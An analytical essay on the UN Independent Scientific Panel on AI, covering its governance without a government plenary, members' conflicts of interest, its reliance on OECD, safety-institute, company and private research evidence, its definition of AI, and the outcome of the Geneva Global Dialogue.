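The UN's climate and biodiversity panels, the IPCC and IPBES, each have a plenary of all member states that decides the rules of procedure, including how experts prepare reports, who approves them and how to handle conflicts of interest. Tony Oweke explains in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Panel has no such body. Its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as apply them.

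In the negotiations over the Panel, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give it guidance on administration and governance, and a bigger role for governments in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. This account comes from Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, the side that mostly lost the argument. The outcome is odd given the G77's case for universal membership, because every state helped to create the Panel, yet the states that cared most about inclusion failed to get governments a standing role in it.

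Still, the Northern governments had good reasons. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and climate politics has made that process increasingly difficult. An AI panel with a plenary would have let the United States, China and Russia argue over every sentence about their companies or their use of surveillance. It would also have been slow. IPBES, the quicker of the two older panels, takes about three years to complete an assessment, whereas the AI Panel has to report every year.

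Independence has a political disadvantage. Governments that have argued over a summary and then approved it find it harder to dismiss later. Only the Panel has approved its report, so a minister who dislikes a finding can ignore it. Oweke thinks that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility and that complete isolation makes the science irrelevant to policy. Both dangers exist, but independence seems the better choice for a panel that must report yearly on such a contested subject.

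The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one possible compromise, in which experts would write the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it. The council was meant to provide political legitimacy without taking over the drafting. The final resolution does not include such a council.

### Conflicts of interest

Even if governments cannot edit a panel's reports, the panel still has to show that nobody else controls what it writes. Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the Panel, whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. Some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The appointments are harder to explain because governments from both North and South had agreed during the negotiations that the Panel should be independent of the industry. Another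 Oxford paper, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had recommended a core committee with no direct ties to industry or government. It would still have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group.

There is a case for including some members with ties to companies, because companies hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI and four such members cannot outvote the other 36. Asked by reporters about private-sector ties, a UN official said the Panel would engage with private laboratories under safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to a summary by Citizen Portal.

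Outsiders cannot easily check those safeguards. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the Panel's report names its donors but includes no declarations of individual members' interests. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests, but this does not mean the public can read the disclosures. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations and to set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside.

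They say that none of this is evidence of capture. They also complain that the report warns about developers testing their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do. That problem would remain even if all four company employees resigned. They also asked whether governments would filter the Panel's findings. The Panel answered that question in September, when it said its first thematic brief was not subject to UN approval.

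In February, Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia, Andrei Neznamov, though it supported the Panel in general. Its representative said he had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". The Assembly appointed him along with the other 39 experts. The formal safeguard is that all members serve in a personal capacity, which is weak protection when an expert's employer belongs to a state.

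Money came up again in September, four days after the Panel published its brief on loss of control. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a Byline Times investigation, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work the Panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation. A conflict of interest does not show that anyone changed a finding, but to judge how much it matters, readers need to know who has which ties and what the Panel did about them.

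A plenary might have helped with this, since governments set the conflict-of-interest policy for experts in the IPCC and IPBES. The Panel's founders kept governments out to protect its independence, and so left the experts largely to write their own conflict-of-interest rules.

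## Dividing the work: proposals and practice

An early plan for dividing the work would have given governments a much larger part in what the Panel does. In August 2024, a year before the General Assembly created the Panel, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed two international reports on AI. Governments would help to write one at the UN, and independent scientists would write the other elsewhere. The plan came out of a workshop held that July by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

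### Two reports, or one with a council

Pouget and colleagues thought that no single report could do everything governments wanted. Involving more countries slows a report down. Covering more topics wins over governments that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, but it gives everyone more to disagree about. Limiting a report to peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

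Under their plan, the UN report would cover AI broadly and take several years, with governments involved much as they are in the IPCC. It would be slow and less independent, but a second, annual report would cover the risks of the most advanced systems. They named three possible hosts for the annual report. The institutes' network was the logical successor to the British-led effort but had an uncertain future. The OECD had a good record with similar work but was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council carried less political baggage but had weaker funding.

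The two reports would need some links, such as memoranda of understanding, observer seats, joint events and a few shared advisers or staff. Pouget and colleagues warned that "excessive entanglement" could slow or compromise the independent report and make the UN process less inclusive.

They also advised against a purely technical UN report led by scientists, because it might dilute the content on risk and still not win governments' backing. The General Assembly created something close to that. The International AI Safety Report has continued as well, so there are two reports, but scientists write both. Yoshua Bengio also leads both, which ties them more closely than a few shared advisers would.

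The worry that the Panel's content would be diluted looks mistaken so far, since its main warning is about weak safeguards and its first thematic brief was on loss of control. The worry about governments' backing is harder to dismiss, because no government has had to endorse anything the Panel wrote.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) aims to get both speed and political backing from a single body. Robert Trager also worked on the Carnegie paper. The UN had a draft resolution by April 2025, and the proposal suggests adding detail to it with four working groups, on capabilities and risks, economic and social impacts, access to AI, and development goals. Each group would publish a report and then an update six months later. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would combine these into an annual report.

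A council of 40 member states would then review the report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, so one government could not hold up the report as it can in the IPCC. Under the proposal, the Panel's risk group would also draw on evidence from the safety institutes and the OECD, and companies would contribute through an advisory council that met at least three times a year.

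### Company reports and joint tests

The case for dividing the work is easiest to see in company reports and model tests, which the Panel cannot produce itself.

Companies that report under the Hiroshima framework answer a questionnaire about how they look for risks before releasing a model, how they protect the model from theft, what they do after an incident and how they label AI-generated content. OECD (2026) presented the framework to the UN as a way to encourage transparency and accountability, alongside a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools for making AI safer or more trustworthy.

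The framework has no independent audit, so publication shows that a company answered, and perhaps that it was willing to be held to its answer, but not that the answer is true. Companies can also choose not to take part. More may take part in the simpler second version, but their answers could be less detailed.

Even unaudited reports would help the Panel with its planned brief on governance instruments, a subject on which it admits the evidence is thin. Comparable answers from dozens of companies would at least show which practices are common. Learning whether those practices reduce harm would require checking the answers against incident records or test results.

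The institutes' network can supply some of the tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint exercise, a pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts when working from a given text, and its abilities in several languages.

Singapore led a larger exercise on languages in 2025, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The testers gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered five areas, among them privacy and violent crime. The effectiveness of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers also found that using an AI model to grade the answers, a method on which most large-scale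 testing depends, was not always a reliable substitute for human grading.

These exercises tested methods on models already open to the public. When an institute tests an unreleased model, it may have commercial or security reasons to keep the results private, and the Panel has no right to see them. Pouget and colleagues noticed the same limit in the first International AI Safety Report, which used only published sources and had no way to include classified or company data.

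### Where the Panel's evidence came from

The reference list of the United Nations Preliminary Report has 386 entries, and it gives a fair idea of how far the division of work had got by July 2026. Eleven entries are for OECD material. Without the repeats, that comes to eight works:

- two papers on competition, which supply figures on how few companies control chips, cloud computing and access to leading models
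- the OECD's AI index and a study of which firms adopt AI
- its surveys of teachers and of 15-year-old students
- a report on disinformation
- the AI incident monitor

The Panel mentions the incident monitor only as an example of an independent database and takes no numbers from it. The OECD's policy database is not on the list, and the Panel cites a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for its count of governance instruments. That choice may be reasonable, because the Panel also counted measures inside companies, but it means the Panel made no visible use of the OECD's best-known AI resource.

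The Panel also doesn't cite the Hiroshima reports or the network's joint tests. Its evidence that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data comes from academic papers. It does cite work by individual institutes. The finding that extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, a team led from the UK's AI Security Institute.

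The Panel relied heavily on two private research groups for its main warning, that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Three of the report's six numbered figures use data from Epoch AI, and one of those also uses the work of METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Neither group answers to any government, so a plan that divides the work only among intergovernmental bodies leaves out some of the Panel's most important sources.

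Companies are also an important source for the Panel. It read the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind directly. Its account of AI finding old software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, appears to rest mostly on Anthropic's documents about its Mythos model. Some support comes from Mozilla, which used the model and fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

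A number's meaning can change as reports cite one another. The Panel wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", citing a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. In 2024, the UN's own advisory body had counted missing endorsements rather than absence from discussions. UNCTAD almost certainly took the number from that count, which it matches.

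The figure of 118 countries was given another meaning at the Dialogue in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker credited it to the "preliminary scientific assessment" and said that the 118 countries are not "meaningfully engaged". The speaker was presenting a two-year-old count of endorsements as a current scientific finding. The claim was also partly out of date, because 163 countries attended the meeting and most of the 118 must have been among them.

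Other claims lose something between the source and the page:

- The Panel reports that "AI developers" use AI to generate 75% of their new code. The reference is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, about Google.
- A health assistant in a "national digital health application" reached 93% accuracy in sorting patients, against 85% for a foreign rival. The reference is a trade magazine's article about a product from Sber, Russia's largest bank, but the Panel names neither the country nor the company.
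- The OECD's disinformation report appears twice, with different findings. In one place the OECD found that national strategies are still the exception. In another it found that most frameworks ignore research on persuasion, a point the Panel had earlier made in a separate sentence without crediting the OECD.

These mistakes don't affect the main conclusions, and the Panel was working fast, but whoever supplied the original material would catch them quickly. Sending the OECD the paragraphs that cite it would take an afternoon, and the rule on informal consultation seems to allow it.

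### A shared definition, with changes

The bodies can combine their evidence only if they mean roughly the same thing by AI. The Panel's definition follows the OECD's closely in places, though the passage doesn't cite it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared the Panel's definition with three earlier ones and found that mentions of the people who build the systems had gradually disappeared.

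| Definition | Objectives of the system | Says that people design it? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Yes, "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, revised 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| The Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

The Panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects that this makes software sound like a creature with a life of its own. The description makes it easy to forget that a company chose the system's data, its goal and when to release it. He expects the wording to influence policy because governments use UN documents as a reference.

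Salvaggio is right about the wording, but its effect is probably smaller than he fears. The Panel wrote elsewhere that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment. The Panel's definition, unlike the EU's, does not determine any company's legal duties. Salvaggio also links the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, but that link is hard to show for a text by 40 people, especially as the OECD had removed "human-defined" three years earlier.

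A more mundane but possibly more important problem is that the OECD and the Panel could end up counting different things, and a researcher who combined their figures might not notice. Citing the OECD's definition and explaining each change would have avoided this with very little effort.

### Gaps that pass from one body to the next

Because the Panel depends on other people's evidence, it inherits the gaps in that evidence. It says that research on AI and the economy concentrates on the United States, Europe, large firms and formal jobs, and that policy based on this research may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. The OECD and the institutes' network are not an obvious choice to fill these gaps, given their membership.

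The Panel's own members fill some of the gaps. Anna Korhonen of Finland co-wrote the paper estimating that over 1,000 unserved languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems. Bilal Mateen of Pakistan worked on a study of an AI tool for clinics in Kenya, and Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates worked on tests for African languages. This is an advantage of choosing experts from 37 countries, but it also means that members are assessing their own research, so another Panel member ought to check what they write about it.

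Voluntary company reporting is harder for the UN to fix. Some of the pressure on companies is coming from national and regional law instead. The Panel notes that providers of high-risk AI in the EU will have to report serious incidents. Brookings lists incident sharing among the subjects of the 2026 G7 summit, to which France also invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. If governments publish the information they collect, the Panel can use it without any powers of its own.

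### What Geneva agreed

On the day the Panel published its report, Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, called for closer links between scientific efforts that had been "largely moving in isolation". In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) named the International AI Safety Report, a set of research priorities drawn up in Singapore and a forthcoming safety report from the Global South. She also wanted to connect the institutes' network with the Panel, so that a wider group of countries could help decide what to measure and how.

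Finlay's version differs from the Carnegie plan, which put more emphasis on keeping the bodies from getting too close. Finlay's seems the better fit for testing. The Panel could tell the institutes which languages and uses lack good tests, and the institutes could run tests for those without giving the Panel any say over the results. The same approach would be riskier for the two scientific reports, which are already close enough.

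Finlay was co-lead of the Dialogue's session on safe and trustworthy AI, so her proposal had a good chance of being heard. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the organisers also asked participants which existing initiatives the Dialogue should build on, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* set aside 90 minutes for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how the different efforts complement each other.

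CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers at the Dialogue. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports delegations from 163 countries, which is a more reliable figure than Brookings's report of all 193 member states.

There was little agreement on the role of other bodies. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise and risks, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The last includes a call for "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", with the UN as the place to bring them together. None of the four areas mentions the OECD, GPAI, the G7 or the institutes, or gives any of them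 a task.

The Panel's description of these bodies does not suggest close contact either. The Panel lists them among other venues for discussion, calls each one "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and proposes a UN platform to complement them. "Ad hoc" fits the OECD poorly, since it has had a standing AI programme for years. The list also misnames GPAI as a "general purpose AI partnership" and uses the old name of the institutes' network, seven months after the members had changed it.

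One advantage of a vague outcome is that informal contacts can start without a negotiation. But these contacts depend on the people involved. If Bengio left either of his posts, the two scientific reports would lose much of their connection.

Before the meeting, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had made a firmer suggestion, that governments work across the first two Dialogues on a paper setting out options for how the institutions could fit together. In November the Center urged the new co-chairs to use the Panel's findings to plan the second Dialogue. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) argues that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks already exists.

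The co-chairs for May 2027 are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis. South Korea belongs to the OECD, GPAI and the institutes' network, while Saint Kitts and Nevis belongs to none of them. The Panel has said it will take on new tasks if member states set them, so the co-chairs could ask governments to request something specific, such as a joint list of missing tests.
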